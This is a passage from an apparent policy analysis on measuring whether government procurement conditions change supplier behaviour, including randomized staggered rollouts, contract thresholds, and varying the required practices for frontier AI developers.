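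The government would then introduce the condition in stages. Suppose 60 small and medium-sized suppliers each sell mainly to one agency. The government draws lots to decide which agencies begin in the first year and which in the third, with 30 suppliers in each group. At the start, 12 firms in each group have an audit.

| After one year | Early group | Late group |
|---|---|---|
| Firms with an audit | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
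| Firms that started after the announcement | 6 | 2 |
| Firms that stopped bidding | 5 | 1 |

Results from the late group suggest that two of the six new audits would have happened anyway. The condition therefore induced about four of the 18 audited firms to get audits, an additionality of 22%. It also seems to have driven away four bidders. A study of only the winners would miss those bidders and might miss most of the induced firms too, so the office has to keep checking the practices of companies that lost or never bid, and may have to pay them to cooperate.

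A difference of six new audits to two could easily be due to chance, so several states would have to pool their results. The estimate may also be too low, because firms in the late group know the condition is coming and may prepare early. Keeping the later dates secret would reduce this problem, but it would also deprive suppliers of the notice that helps them comply.

If the condition applied only to contracts above $1 million, researchers could also compare firms with contracts just above and just below that amount, as they did with affirmative action plans. They would have to check whether agencies or suppliers were splitting contracts to stay below the threshold.

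Neither method works for frontier developers, because there are too few of them and a developer that changes its training for one agency changes it for every agency. The government could instead vary which practices it requires. It might choose six practices that few developers follow, require three chosen at random in the first year, and add the other three in the third year. If the five US developers adopted the first three practices much faster than the remaining three, the requirement would be a likely reason. With so few companies and practices, researchers would also need internal records showing when and why each developer decided to change.

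Assessors should inspect actual practices in both groups, because if they relied on certificates alone, they would count compliance on paper as change. They should check again a few years after the contracts end to see which practices the companies have kept.
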